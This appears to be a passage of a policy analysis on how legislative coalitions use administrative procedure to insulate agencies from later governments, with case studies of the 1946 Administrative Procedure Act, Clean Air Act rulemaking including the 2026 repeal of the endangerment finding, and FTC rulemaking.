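One of de Figueiredo's two historical cases is the Federal Radio Commission, which Congress created in 1927. Broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted the crowded airwaves sorted out, and the broadcasters had no organised opponents to fear. Congress gave the commission wide discretion to act in the "public interest" and let each commissioner decide on licences within a region, which was quick but left the agency open to later appointees with different views. The 1934 act that created the Federal Communications Commission kept most of this discretion. The case fits the theory, although Congress might also have granted discretion because it knew little about a new industry.

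Tariffs were more contested. Republicans controlled both houses in eighteen of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in five. Tariffs usually went up under Republicans and down under Democrats. In 1934 the Democrats gave the president power over tariffs, expecting that even a Republican president would favour freer trade than a Republican Congress would. The party that was usually out of power thus insulated its policy, which the dominant party had not done. The Democrats only had to transfer authority, so they needed no elaborate procedure. The case is weaker evidence that unequal chances of holding power prevent cooperation, because the two parties may simply have had little to gain from compromise on tariffs.

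The American states allow a more systematic test, because each could decide whether to adopt its own general administrative procedure act. *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts* (de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh 2004) uses the states' records to test five hypotheses from the literature about when a state would adopt one. Adoption was more likely when Democrats had a legislative supermajority but faced a Republican governor, and when Democratic control seemed likely to be temporary.

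The finding about governors fits a fear of bureaucratic drift, because the governor's appointees would run the agencies. The finding about temporary control fits Moe's argument and the insulation game. Both findings concern general procedure acts, so they are evidence against Asimow's view that legislators write such acts mainly to get accurate and acceptable rules. But the theory predicts the same behaviour from any party that expects to lose power, and the pattern was distinctively Democratic, perhaps because Democrats had more regulatory programmes to protect. The study also examines why states adopted these acts, not whether the acts succeeded in binding later governments.

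### Why statutes protect less in parliamentary systems

A statute can insulate an agency only as long as the statute survives. *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* (Moe and Caldwell 1994) compares presidential and parliamentary systems on this point. In the United States, the veto players who make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, so Moe and Caldwell thought a bargain would usually last once it became law. Moe likewise expected choices made when an agency is created to outlast later ones. The political scientist David Lewis has since studied how long American agencies survive.

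In a parliamentary system, one majority normally controls both the legislature and the executive. It can pass laws easily, and so can the majority that replaces it. If Britain created the Licensing Agency, a new government with a secure majority could abolish its hearing requirement with an ordinary Act of Parliament. The old coalition would have made the agency clumsy and gained little protection, so Moe and Caldwell did not expect parliamentary governments to insulate agencies in the American way.

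De Figueiredo thinks the reciprocity game describes these systems better. Policy can still be stable, but the stability comes from closely matched parties leaving each other's programmes alone, since each expects to lose office at some point. A party that expects to govern for decades has less reason to leave its rival's programmes alone.

American coalitions cannot count on complete protection either. A successor that wins the House, the Senate and the presidency can repeal the statute. One that wins only the presidency can still move policy within the limits of the law, as the agency in the earlier example did when it moved policy from 5 to 7 and Congress could not reverse it.

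### The democratic objection

Suppose the Licensing Agency's founders lose an election to a party that promised to change the testing rules. The new government must first commission a study, hold hearings and survive a lawsuit, because of procedures the founders wrote. If this takes longer than its term of office, the voters may never get the changes they voted for.

*Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Stephenson, 2008) sets out the general form of this objection. Most agency decisions trade one value against another, such as safety against cost, and in a democracy those trade-offs should follow the majority's wishes. Elected politicians respond to majorities more than appointed officials do, so it seems that the more control politicians have over an agency, the better its policies will reflect what most people want. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2001 that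 democratic values favour the strongest feasible presidential control over administrative decisions. Many critics of that view appeal to other values, such as the rule of law, or say that Congress represents the public better. According to Stephenson, few of them dispute that giving power to the most responsive politician makes policy more responsive.

Stephenson does dispute the objection, though he grants most of its assumptions. In his model, officials have no special expertise and do not respond to voters at all. Presidents match the typical voter on average, but each one is some way to the left or right. These differences do not cancel out for someone who has to live under each president. Insulation makes it harder for a president to move the agency, and each further step is harder than the last, so it restrains extreme presidents more than moderate ones.

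One of his examples concerns the share of its enforcement budget that the Department of Justice spends on immigration cases. The typical voter wants 3 per cent and the career staff want 2. A Democratic president would choose 1 per cent and a Republican 5, and each party has an even chance of winning.

| Arrangement | Under a Democrat | Under a Republican | Average distance from the voter's 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
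| President has full control | 1% | 5% | 2 points |
| Staff have full control | 2% | 2% | 1 point |
| President moves policy a third of the way | 1.67% | 3% | 0.67 points |

Under full presidential control, policy matches what the voter wants on average but misses by two points every time. Moderate insulation makes policy slightly too low on average but keeps it closer to what the voter wants.

The gain is smaller when the agency's preferences are further from voters' preferences. In another of Stephenson's examples, the Environmental Protection Agency wants a limit on a pollutant five times as strict as the one voters want. Letting the president move policy three-quarters of the way, rather than all the way, reduces the average error by only about 14 per cent. The best level of insulation also falls when presidents follow public opinion closely, and when voters' wishes or circumstances change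 quickly. Frontier AI changes quickly, so an agency that regulates it should probably have less insulation than one in a settled field.

The best level of insulation also depends on how long each president's changes last. It is lower if they disappear when she leaves office. If they last, as notice-and-comment rules do, each new president starts from her predecessor's policy and moves it part of the way toward her own, so swings in opposite directions partly cancel out.

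Stephenson's reply justifies making change difficult but not impossible. It would support requiring the Licensing Agency to hold a hearing before weakening a test, but not requiring a procedure so long that no government could finish it. Stephenson also leaves open whether American agencies are already too insulated.

When coalitions choose whether to insulate their own programmes, those that seldom win want insulation most, according to de Figueiredo's game. This is a problem if they seldom win because most voters disagree with them, since their programmes are then far from what the majority wants and Stephenson's model recommends less insulation. But a group may also lose because its supporters, though numerous, are badly organised, as Mancur Olson's argument would predict for people who want protection from rare disasters. Insulating its programme could then bring policy closer to what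 most people want, even if it frustrates the next government.

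## The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946

For more than a decade, Democrats loyal to President Franklin Roosevelt opposed general procedural limits on federal agencies. In May 1946, six months before their party lost both houses of Congress, they helped pass the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) argues that these Democrats changed their position because they expected to lose power and wanted their policies to be harder to undo. If so, the most important procedural statute in American government is a leading example of a coalition binding its successors. Several historians think this explanation is wrong or at best half right.

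### The fight over the New Deal agencies

Roosevelt's New Deal, the programme of relief and economic regulation that began in 1933, created sixty agencies in its first sixteen months. Kovacs's *Avoiding Authoritarianism in the Administrative Procedure Act* traces the campaign against them to the American Bar Association. The association's committee on administrative law objected that the same agency could make rules, prosecute people for breaking them and judge the case, often without court review. By 1938 the committee's chairman, Roscoe Pound, was accusing the agencies of "administrative absolutism". Many Americans shared the worry, and 45 per cent of respondents in a 1936 poll thought Roosevelt's policies could lead to a dictatorship.

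Republicans and many southern Democrats also wanted to stop the New Deal itself. At first they could rely on conservative judges, who issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws within two years of Roosevelt's inauguration. After the Supreme Court began upholding those laws in 1937, opponents turned to procedural legislation.

Their main attempt was the Walter–Logan bill, which Congress passed in 1940. It would have let anyone with a substantial interest demand a public hearing on any rule less than three years old, and let a federal appeals court review new rules immediately. It also exempted nearly every agency created before 1933. Concern for fairness does not easily explain that exemption, since a railway facing the old Interstate Commerce Commission deserved a fair hearing as much as an employer facing the new National Labor Relations Board.

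Roosevelt vetoed the bill in December, objecting that it would expose the government to "never-ending lawsuits". He also wanted Congress to wait for a report from a committee his attorney general had appointed. The House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override the veto.

| House vote on Walter–Logan, 1940 (for–against) | Northern Democrats | Southern Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
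| To pass the bill | 45–71 | 84–21 | 151–2 |
| To override the veto | 12–93 | 27–30 | 114–2 |

### McNollgast's explanation

McNollgast start from what procedure costs an agency. They write the cost of making a rule as

C(R) = K(P) + f(|R − R₀|, P)

where P is the amount of procedure, R is the rule the agency chooses and R₀ is the rule the enacting coalition had in mind. K is a burden on every decision, including faithful ones. The second part, f, grows as the agency moves away from the bargain. A coalition whose own appointees run the agency gains little from f, because they would choose something close to R₀ anyway, and it still has to pay K. Once its opponents may soon appoint the agency's head, f becomes worth paying for. The model therefore predicts that a secure, united coalition will leave its agencies free, and that it will accept procedure when it expects to share or lose control.

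On this account, Democrats were secure in 1940 but no longer so by 1946, when Roosevelt was dead and his successor, Harry Truman, looked weak. A Republican who won the presidency in 1948 could have appointed opponents of the New Deal to run its agencies and vetoed any bill to reverse what they did. The APA would have required those appointees to announce their plans, hear from the New Deal's supporters and defend the result in court.

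The courts had also changed since 1935, when judicial review threatened the New Deal. Roosevelt had appointed most of the Supreme Court and, by McNollgast's count, 184 lower federal court judges, so judicial review now looked like a way to protect the New Deal.

McNollgast argue that Republicans agreed to restrict a president who might soon be one of their own because they could not be sure of winning. The act would slow new regulation and give companies better hearings if a Democrat stayed in office, and Republicans could still repeal New Deal laws outright if they won both Congress and the presidency. Members of both parties also gained from shifting power from the president to Congress. Truman may have signed because he shared the Democrats' fears, or because Congress could have overridden a veto.

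### What the evidence can show

McNollgast test part of this using votes on the Walter–Logan bill. They score each member of Congress on two scales derived from voting records, one for support of federal intervention in the economy and the other for civil rights. Scores on the economic scale strongly predicted votes on the bill, even among Democrats alone. The civil rights scale had no significant effect in the main results, although their model had predicted one.

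This is good evidence that members in 1940 saw procedure as part of the fight over economic policy. It is weaker evidence of whether they also cared about fairness, because the second scale largely reflects regional divisions, and a southern Democrat who opposed civil rights laws could still want fair hearings for companies. These votes also cannot show why Democrats changed their minds later. Both houses passed the APA by voice vote, so there is no record of who supported it.

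The timing supports McNollgast's explanation less well than they suggest. According to Kovacs, sponsors introduced the eventual APA bill in June 1944, months before Roosevelt won a fourth term. His administration had already begun working with the Senate Judiciary Committee on a compromise. Doubts about Truman cannot explain why those talks began, though they may explain why Democrats let the bill pass in 1946.

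The war is another possible explanation for the Act. It brought 26 new agencies, including the Office of Price Administration, which rationed more than 90 per cent of consumer goods. People blamed the agencies for shortages and inflation, and a House committee investigated them for exceeding their authority. Even New Deal liberals came to distrust officials with so much power, so they could have wanted limits on agencies regardless of who won in 1948.

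*Engineering the Modern Administrative State* (Rodriguez and Weingast 2021), co-written by a member of McNollgast, raises a further difficulty. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 contained elaborate procedures, although Democrats then controlled the presidency and Congress by wide margins. The 1999 model predicts little procedure under those conditions. Rodriguez and Weingast see the procedures as part of an unspoken bargain with the Supreme Court, in which politicians decided what to regulate and judges made sure that agencies followed a fair process. So a coalition may add procedure because it needs judges to uphold its laws, even when it does not fear the next election.

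### Compromise, lawyers and conservative victory

The legal scholar George Shepherd called the APA a "fierce compromise". According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's (2022) summary of his 1996 history, the Act followed years of shifting coalitions and failed bills, including an early Bar Association proposal for a special court to oversee agencies. Conservatives wanted stricter controls in 1946 but offered no amendments because they feared upsetting the deal. Shepherd's account supports McNollgast on many points, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because it grew out of research he did for their project.

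James Brazier's *An Anti–New Dealer Legacy* (1996) also describes a long struggle for political advantage, but gives Democratic foresight a smaller part. In his view, hostility to bureaucracy and weak bargaining by the attorney general "painted Truman into a corner" while a national railway strike occupied him. A president in that position might sign an act that protected his party's policies without having planned that effect.

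In *The Origins of the APA*, Rabkin rejects the idea that the New Deal's survival was at stake. He notes that even the Walter–Logan bill required little procedure for making rules and let ordinary agency employees hear cases. He traces the APA's provisions to the reports of the attorney general's committee, which split seven to four in 1941. The majority's bill contained no procedure for developing rules. Three of the dissenters, who were closer to the Bar Association, proposed seven pages of rulemaking requirements, including advance notice in the *Federal Register*. The Bar Association then drafted the 1944 bill as a compromise between the two reports.

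Notice and comment, the part of the APA that would best protect New Deal rules from a Republican president, came mainly from critics of the agencies. McNollgast can reply that Democrats accepted their opponents' proposal once it suited them, but this is a weaker claim than that New Dealers assembled the package themselves.

The Bar Association's role also suggests that lawyers were looking after their own profession. Roosevelt accused them of this when he vetoed Walter–Logan, and the APA did impose its strictest requirements on formal hearings, where parties most need lawyers. But their clients wanted strict hearings too, so these provisions alone are not enough to establish whose interests the lawyers were serving. The choice of agencies is better evidence of motive, because lawyers seeking work or reformers seeking fairness would want procedure everywhere. Walter–Logan mostly singled out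 New Deal agencies, while the APA covered nearly all agencies outside defence. Political hostility to the New Deal therefore seems to have shaped Walter–Logan much more than the APA.

Eskridge and Ferejohn (2023), in *The APA as a Super-Statute*, argue that over the long debate conservatives came to accept that powerful agencies would stay, and liberals came to accept safeguards against secret or arbitrary rules. Eskridge and Ferejohn call the result a "deep compromise" rather than a truce between tired opponents. Such a compromise should survive changes of government, and the APA has. After winning Congress in 1946, Republicans cut back New Deal labour law by passing the Taft–Hartley Act over Truman's veto, but they left the APA alone.

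Republicans left the APA alone, which Rabkin takes as evidence that it had not been a painful concession. This is weak evidence for the Truman years, when Republicans had good reason to keep limits on a Democratic president's agencies. But they also left it unchanged in 1953 and 1954, when they held both Congress and the presidency. McNollgast answers that President Eisenhower was not hostile to the New Deal. If so, no Republican president tried to dismantle the New Deal by administrative means until 1981, and the APA's protection of it went untested for 35 years.

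In *Power Corrupts*, Bremer points to deportation cases as a sign that there was less political will behind the APA than scholars usually acknowledge. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that deportation hearings must follow the APA, Congress exempted them the same year.

Fear of losing the presidency probably made Democrats readier to accept the APA, but it did not start the negotiations or supply most of the text. No New Deal legislator is known to have said in 1945 or 1946 that the bill would restrain a Republican president, and Asimow found nothing of the kind in the legislative history. McNollgast quote a Senate committee's statement that the bill would secure "the effectuation of the declared policy of Congress", but any Congress might want that, whatever it expected at the next election. Legislators may have had good reason to keep an electoral motive quiet while they needed Republican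 votes, so private letters would be a better place to look for it.

### Repealing a rule

The APA made regulations harder to repeal, whether or not Congress intended this. It defines "rule making" to include amending and repealing a rule as well as writing one, so an agency generally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal a regulation.

The APA's rulemaking provisions placed only a modest burden on agencies in 1946. Martin Shapiro, whose account McNollgast cite, considered them an almost total victory for New Deal liberals, because agencies did not have to compile a record for judges and could lose in court only if they had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. Judges later asked for much more. *The Decision of 1946* connects this change to another law from the same summer, which reorganised Congress's committees so that they could supervise agencies more closely. That supervision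 did not develop as planned, and courts reinterpreted the APA to supply controls of their own. Because judges created these protections later, the Democrats of 1946 could hardly have counted on them.

The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *State Farm* shows how strong judicial review under the Act had become. In 1977, under President Carter, the Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. President Reagan's appointees repealed the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. They held a comment period and argued that the rule might save few lives, because carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in almost all their cars and owners could detach most of these belts. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued.

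The carmakers argued that judges should treat the repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place. The Court held instead that an agency revoking a rule is changing settled policy and must justify the change under the same test that applies to a new rule. All nine justices found that the agency had failed this test because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since those belts protect a driver who does nothing. The other four would have given the election more weight, because they thought a new administration may reasonably reassess the costs and benefits of its predecessor's rules as long as it stays within the statute and considers the evidence.

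The department could have tried again with a better explanation. Instead, in 1984, it issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection unless states with two-thirds of the population passed acceptable seat-belt laws. The states did not meet that condition, so the requirement stayed, and the administration enforced a version of the rule it had set out to abolish.

This is the kind of obstacle that McNollgast think New Deal Democrats wanted, but in their formula it becomes harder for an agency to act as it moves away from the enacting coalition's bargain, whereas the APA makes it harder to move away from whatever rule is in force. The rule in *State Farm* was four years old and had nothing to do with the New Deal. If Reagan's appointees had lawfully repealed it, a later Democrat would have needed the full procedure to bring it back. The APA therefore helps a coalition only if its agencies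 finish their rules before it loses office, and it slows them down while they try. By the APA's fiftieth anniversary, Shapiro (1996) was complaining in *A Golden Anniversary?* that rulemaking had become painfully slow and costly.

The APA's procedure proved more durable than friendly courts. McNollgast argue that Democrats wanted judges, rather than Republican appointees at the agencies, to decide what New Deal statutes meant. In 1984, a year after *State Farm*, the Supreme Court gave much of that power to the agencies, which kept it until 2024. During those years, agencies still had to follow the APA's procedure to change a rule.

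## Clean Air Act rulemaking from 1977 to 2026

In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wide powers under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, and said little about how the agency must make its rules. In 1977 Congress added a much more demanding procedure. McCubbins and colleagues used this change as the main example in their 1989 article. Almost fifty years after the change, the EPA had to follow the same procedure to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

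### How a court upset the bargain of 1970

The 1970 amendments required the EPA to set uniform national standards for air quality. Each state had to write a plan for meeting the standards, and the agency could reject the plan. New factories had to meet federal emission standards. Nobody knew how much pollution companies could afford to remove, so Congress gave the agency flexibility. It could make rules informally, and courts could overturn them only if they were arbitrary and capricious.

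The amendments did not clearly cover places where the air was already cleaner than the standards required. The EPA decided that states could let pollution there rise to the national limit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the agency to reject any state plan that let clean air deteriorate significantly. The Supreme Court divided equally in 1973, which left the ruling in place. In 1974 the EPA issued rules for the "prevention of significant deterioration" that sorted clean regions into three classes, from those where almost any change counted as significant to those where pollution could rise to the national limit.

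McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress had not intended this policy. The judge relied on five items of legislative history, only one of which came from Congress before the amendments passed. Legislators then argued about the policy for the next five years, which would be unlikely if they had wanted it all along.

The ruling helped the older industrial regions. Controlling pollution usually costs less in a new factory than in an old one, so strict standards in dirty cities gave companies a reason to close old plants and build in cleaner places. The 1974 rules made the requirements for building in those cleaner places almost as strict. This suited the House, where 22 of the 43 members of the responsible committee came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest by 1977. The Senate gave more weight to thinly populated states that wanted development, and the Nixon administration asked Congress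 to drop the requirement. But the court had moved policy toward what the House wanted, so the House had no reason to help reverse the change. This is why it is difficult for Congress to correct policy after the fact. The law it finally passed in 1977 differed little from the EPA's 1974 rules.

The Senate's votes fit this account less well. In 1976 Senator William Scott of Virginia proposed to bar federal standards stricter than the national ones while a commission studied the question. The Senate rejected his proposal 74 to 17. If most senators wanted the old policy back and only the House stood in the way, more of them should have voted to suspend the new one. Some may have thought the vote pointless or come to like the new policy.

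### What Congress added in 1977

Section 307(d) of the Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*) sets out a hybrid procedure that replaces the APA's for a long list of EPA rules, including emission standards for new vehicles.

By the day it proposes a rule, the EPA must open a *docket*, a public file that anyone may inspect and copy. The proposal must summarise the facts behind it, how the agency obtained and analysed them, and its main legal interpretations and policy considerations. The docket must already contain all the data the proposal relies on. If the proposal differs in an important way from pertinent recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences or the Act's own scientific review committee, the EPA must explain why.

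The agency must then accept written comments, give people a chance to speak, and keep the record open for another 30 days so that they can respond to each other. It must also disclose the drafts it sent to the White House for review and other agencies' comments on them. When it issues the final rule, it must explain any major changes and respond to every significant comment. The rule may not rely on data that is not in the docket by the date it is issued.

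Anyone challenging a national rule must file within 60 days, and only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The House had wanted judges to require substantial evidence, but the final law kept the arbitrary and capricious test. Judges may consider only a defined record, which excludes the White House drafts even though they are public. They may hear only objections that someone raised during the comment period. A challenger whose grounds arose later must first ask the EPA to reconsider. The rule stays in force in the meantime unless the agency or the court suspends it, which they may do for up to three months.

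The section also allows a court to strike down a rule for procedural errors only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the rule would have been significantly different without them.

### Whose influence the procedure protected

According to McCubbins and colleagues, the House wanted elaborate procedure because it would help established industry, and industry witnesses strongly supported most of the changes. The House also asked for cross-examination at hearings and the power for either chamber to veto an EPA rule. The Senate refused the veto, and written rebuttals replaced cross-examination.

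The Senate also insisted that the EPA keep a simple process for reviewing state plans, which contained most of the rules for existing plants. Established companies therefore gained more influence over national standards than over the rules that applied to them most directly.

A dispute about car repairs is a clearer example of legislators using procedure to help a particular group, in this case independent mechanics. The 1970 amendments made carmakers guarantee their pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles. Independent mechanics feared that carmakers would honour the guarantee only if owners used authorised dealers. The House proposed a guarantee of 18 months, which the EPA could extend only with the consent of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission had already warned that the longer guarantee might harm competition, so the House could guess that it would refuse. Congress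 settled on two years or 24,000 miles and dropped the commission's veto.

The House was less successful in protecting the EPA from the president. The Justice Department represented the agency in court, so an administration that disliked a rule could defend it badly. The House tried to give the EPA its own lawyers for most cases, but the department kept overall control, and the agency's lawyers gained a formal role in planning litigation.

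These episodes are good evidence that legislators fought over procedure because they expected it to affect policy, but weaker evidence for the whole theory. McCubbins and colleagues chose air pollution to illustrate their model and describe their history as a set of examples. They also infer what each chamber wanted partly from the membership of its committees, then cite bills those committees wrote as confirmation. Finally, a judge's ruling upset the 1970 bargain, and a fuller EPA docket would not have prevented it.

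### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and told the agency to decide from the science whether they endanger health or welfare. The EPA concluded in 2009 that six of them do. This endangerment finding supported vehicle emission standards under three administrations, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. As in 1972, a court ruling had changed policy without a new statute.

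The second Trump administration decided to remove the finding and the standards. The EPA signed its proposal on 29 July 2025 and published it on 1 August. It scheduled online hearings for 19 and 20 August, with a third day if enough people signed up (EPA 2025). It extended the comment period to 22 September, about a month after the hearings, as the 1977 procedure requires. The EPA received more than 570,000 comments, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*.

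EPA announced the final rule on 12 February 2026 and published it on 18 February with a response to comments and an economic analysis. The rule took effect on 20 April. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, carmakers no longer have to measure, control or report greenhouse gas emissions, even for vehicles they have already built.

Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on the day of publication. A coalition that included 24 states followed on 19 March. In April, many of the same groups and 24 state attorneys general asked the EPA to reconsider. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, they argued that the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal because the agency had relied on technical analyses it carried out after the comment period closed. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA faces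 lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, reported a further challenge in June by environmental and health groups that considered the agency's procedure inadequate.

The court has moved slowly. On 22 April it set deadlines for preliminary motions and postponed the main briefs until it had ruled on those motions (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). In mid-August there was still no schedule for the main briefs (Watts Up With That?, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). On 5 October the judges refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal while their case continues (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). The repeal stayed in force, with no ruling on whether it is lawful.

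### What the procedure forced and what it allowed

The repeal took effect fifteen months after President Trump returned to office. The EPA took less than seven of those months to go from proposal to final rule, near the fast end of the range that Van Arsdale and Frazier cite for federal rules. An agency that makes one rule its priority can evidently finish it quickly despite a fuller docket and half a million comments.

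The comments may have affected the agency's reasons for the final rule. The proposal included a scientific argument as an alternative to the legal ones, and the final rule dropped it. The agency now argues mainly that the Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the comments caused this change or the agency's lawyers preferred the legal argument. But section 307(d) requires the agency to publish the data and methods behind its factual claims and answer its critics, while a claim about what a statute means requires much less evidence. A successor that wants to avoid the heaviest duties therefore has a reason to rely on legal arguments.

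The EPA also concluded that vehicle standards have no material effect on the harms described in 2009. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) argue in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the repeal therefore still depends on a scientific judgment that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter. If so, the complaint about late analyses is serious, because the public could not comment on evidence that did not yet exist. However, the 1977 law requires the agency to put its data in the docket before it issues the rule, and does not forbid late analysis as such.

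Even if judges agree that the EPA broke procedural rules, the challengers must show that following them would probably have changed the result significantly. This is hardest to show when an agency has already decided what it wants, yet that is the kind of successor that procedure is supposed to restrain. The EPA also describes its grounds for the repeal as independent of each other, presumably so that the repeal can stand if one fails. The challengers may have a better chance attacking the EPA's legal argument, since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

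The procedure also did not preserve the old standards during the lawsuit. Carmakers can now sell vehicles that don't meet them, and a later ruling would not change what those vehicles emit. A slow court helps the administration in this respect, because the repeal stays in force while the case continues. But delay could also hurt the repeal. Menton, a blogger who supports it, fears that the case will outlast the presidential term and that a Democratic successor will abandon the EPA's position before the Supreme Court can rule.

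The procedure made the administration work through climate policy in stages. The February rule left limits on power plants and other stationary sources in place (Foley & Lardner, *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*). On 14 September, the EPA issued a separate rule that repealed most of the 2024 standards for power plants (Danish, Fleming and Schultz, 2026, *EPA Rollback Puts Power Plant GHG Rules In Flux*). A coalition of mostly Democratic states and municipalities challenged that rule too, on 1 October.

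In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected the Trump administration's attempt to have the Biden administration's limit on soot revoked, along with arguments from industry groups and Republican-led states that the EPA had lacked the power to issue it (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). Asking a court to remove a rule can be quicker than repealing it, but if the administration still wants to remove this limit, it will probably have to repeal it through section 307(d).

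In the greenhouse gas case, environmental groups and state governments are now relying on the 1977 docket and duty to respond, which the House meant to benefit established manufacturers. The case shows how much a procedure protects the policy in force when a hostile successor arrives. It cannot show whether procedure keeps an agency faithful to its founders, because the coalition of 1977 had no agreed policy on climate change.

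That protection may depend on which argument wins. If the EPA had repealed the finding on scientific grounds, a later administration could have followed the same steps to make a new one. But if the Supreme Court accepts that the Act gives the agency no authority over these emissions, the EPA will not be able to restore the standards through rulemaking, and their supporters will need a new law from Congress.

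## Federal Trade Commission rulemaking since 1975

In 2025 a federal court struck down a rule that would have made subscriptions easier to cancel, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had left out an analysis that Congress has required since 1980. The FTC polices unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. Its consumer protection rules must go through a hybrid procedure even more demanding than the EPA's, and the agency started almost no new rules of this kind in the four decades after 1980.

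### The acts of 1975 and 1980

The FTC originally worked case by case, ordering one company at a time to stop a practice. It first claimed the power to write binding rules in 1962. Oil refiners and their trade associations challenged the claim, and in 1973 the D.C. Circuit sided with the agency, as TechFreedom (2021), a think tank that doubts the ruling, recounts. Business groups then wanted trial-like safeguards on the power they had failed to defeat in court, while consumer advocates wanted Congress to confirm it and help them take part in rulemaking. The Magnuson–Moss Act of 1975 gave each side some of what it wanted.

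The act authorised the FTC to define unfair or deceptive practices by rule, under what is now section 18 of the FTC Act. In return, the agency had to hold an oral hearing if anyone asked for one. Where parties disputed an important fact, those affected could cross-examine witnesses, though people with the same interest might have to share a representative. The FTC had to state in the final rule how common the practice was and how the rule would affect small businesses and consumers. Courts would review whether substantial evidence supported the rule.

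The act also let the FTC pay the legal and expert costs of groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. Congress repealed this subsidy in 1994 but kept the hearings.

In the late 1970s the FTC pursued rules on used cars, funerals, hearing aids, health spas and many other subjects. A 1978 proposal to restrict television advertising to children caused the most anger. According to a critic's article reposted on a blog, *return of national nanny* (2022), the *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny" and Congress briefly cut off its funding in 1980.

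The industries facing these rules, and their allies in Congress, secured further procedural requirements in the FTC Improvements Act of 1980. Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, lists the combined requirements. Before proposing a rule, the FTC must publish an advance notice describing its aims and the alternatives, and send it to two congressional committees. It must analyse the costs and benefits of the proposal and of each alternative, and publish a second analysis with the final rule. It must also keep a public record of meetings with outsiders. The advance notice lets companies and legislators object before the agency has drafted a rule.

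### How much the procedure slowed the agency

Lubbers compared how long the FTC took to make rules with and without these requirements.

| Rules | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rules, exempt from the 1975 procedure and still in force | 10 | 2.9 years |
| New rules under the hybrid procedure | 7 | 5.6 years |
| Amendments under the hybrid procedure | 9 | 5.3 years |
| Rules that Congress let the FTC make by ordinary notice and comment, 1993–2009 | 12 | 287 days |

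The FTC also abandoned six hybrid proceedings after an average of almost nine years. Lubbers concludes that Congress should let the agency use ordinary notice and comment.

The last row exaggerates the effect of procedure. Neither the ten earlier rules nor the final twelve went through the hybrid process, yet the earlier ones took almost four times as long. Congress had ordered most of the final twelve, often with a deadline, and had already settled part of their content. The slowest of them, a rule on commercial email that Congress had permitted but not required, took three years. It is fairer to compare the rules that the FTC chose to make, which took roughly twice as long after the change as before it.

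Seven rules are too few to establish how much of the increase came from procedure. The FTC finished three of them before the 1980 act, in an average of 2.8 years, about as fast as the earlier rules. Courts then rejected one of the three and most of another. The other four averaged 7.6 years, but three dated from 1975 and 1976, and the FTC finished them under Reagan appointees who disliked regulation. The hearings also did not cause all of the used-car rule's delay, because Congress vetoed its first version in 1982, using a power that the Supreme Court struck down a year later.

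Lubbers also timed many of the hybrid rules from the advance notice, because the law requires that step, but timed the ordinary ones from the proposal. Timing the nine amendments from their proposals, using the dates Lubbers gives, lowers their average from 5.3 years to about 4.3, which is still much longer than the average for ordinary rules.

Average durations also leave out rules that the FTC never attempted. Lubbers found only one new hybrid rulemaking between 1980 and 2015, an offshoot of an older rule on franchises. If the procedure discouraged the agency from proposing rules, that may have been its largest effect. Scholars disagree about how much procedure slows rulemaking at other agencies.

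Walters (2022), in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*, blames the decline on business lobbying, pressure from Congress and agency leaders who opposed regulation, more than on the statute. The FTC had also slowed itself down, because its own regulations added two of the steps on Lubbers's list, a staff report and at least 60 days of comment on the reports from the hearing. Walters began the article while working for a commissioner who wanted more rules, so it is partly advocacy, but later commissions tested its prediction that the FTC could make rules if it wanted to.

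### Lawsuits, simpler hearings and other powers

After 1980 the FTC relied mainly on lawsuits, settlements and non-binding guides. A company that breaks the FTC Act for the first time usually pays no fine. For four decades the agency partly made up for this by asking courts to order refunds under another section of the Act, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. According to Walters, the agency then dropped its attempt to recover nearly $500 million from a drug company. The decision made rules more valuable to the agency, since a company that breaks one can owe both penalties and refunds.

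Three months later the commission's Democratic majority simplified its internal procedures through the *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (FTC, 2021), which took effect on the day of publication. According to ANA (2024), the national advertisers' association, the changes gave commissioners a larger role in setting hearing agendas and deciding which facts were in dispute, and abolished appeals against the hearing officer's rulings. Two commissioners dissented, and one of them, Christine Wilson, argued in a speech that faster rulemaking undermined Congress's intent. A later majority could restore the old procedures just as quickly, but the commission cannot remove steps that are in the statute.

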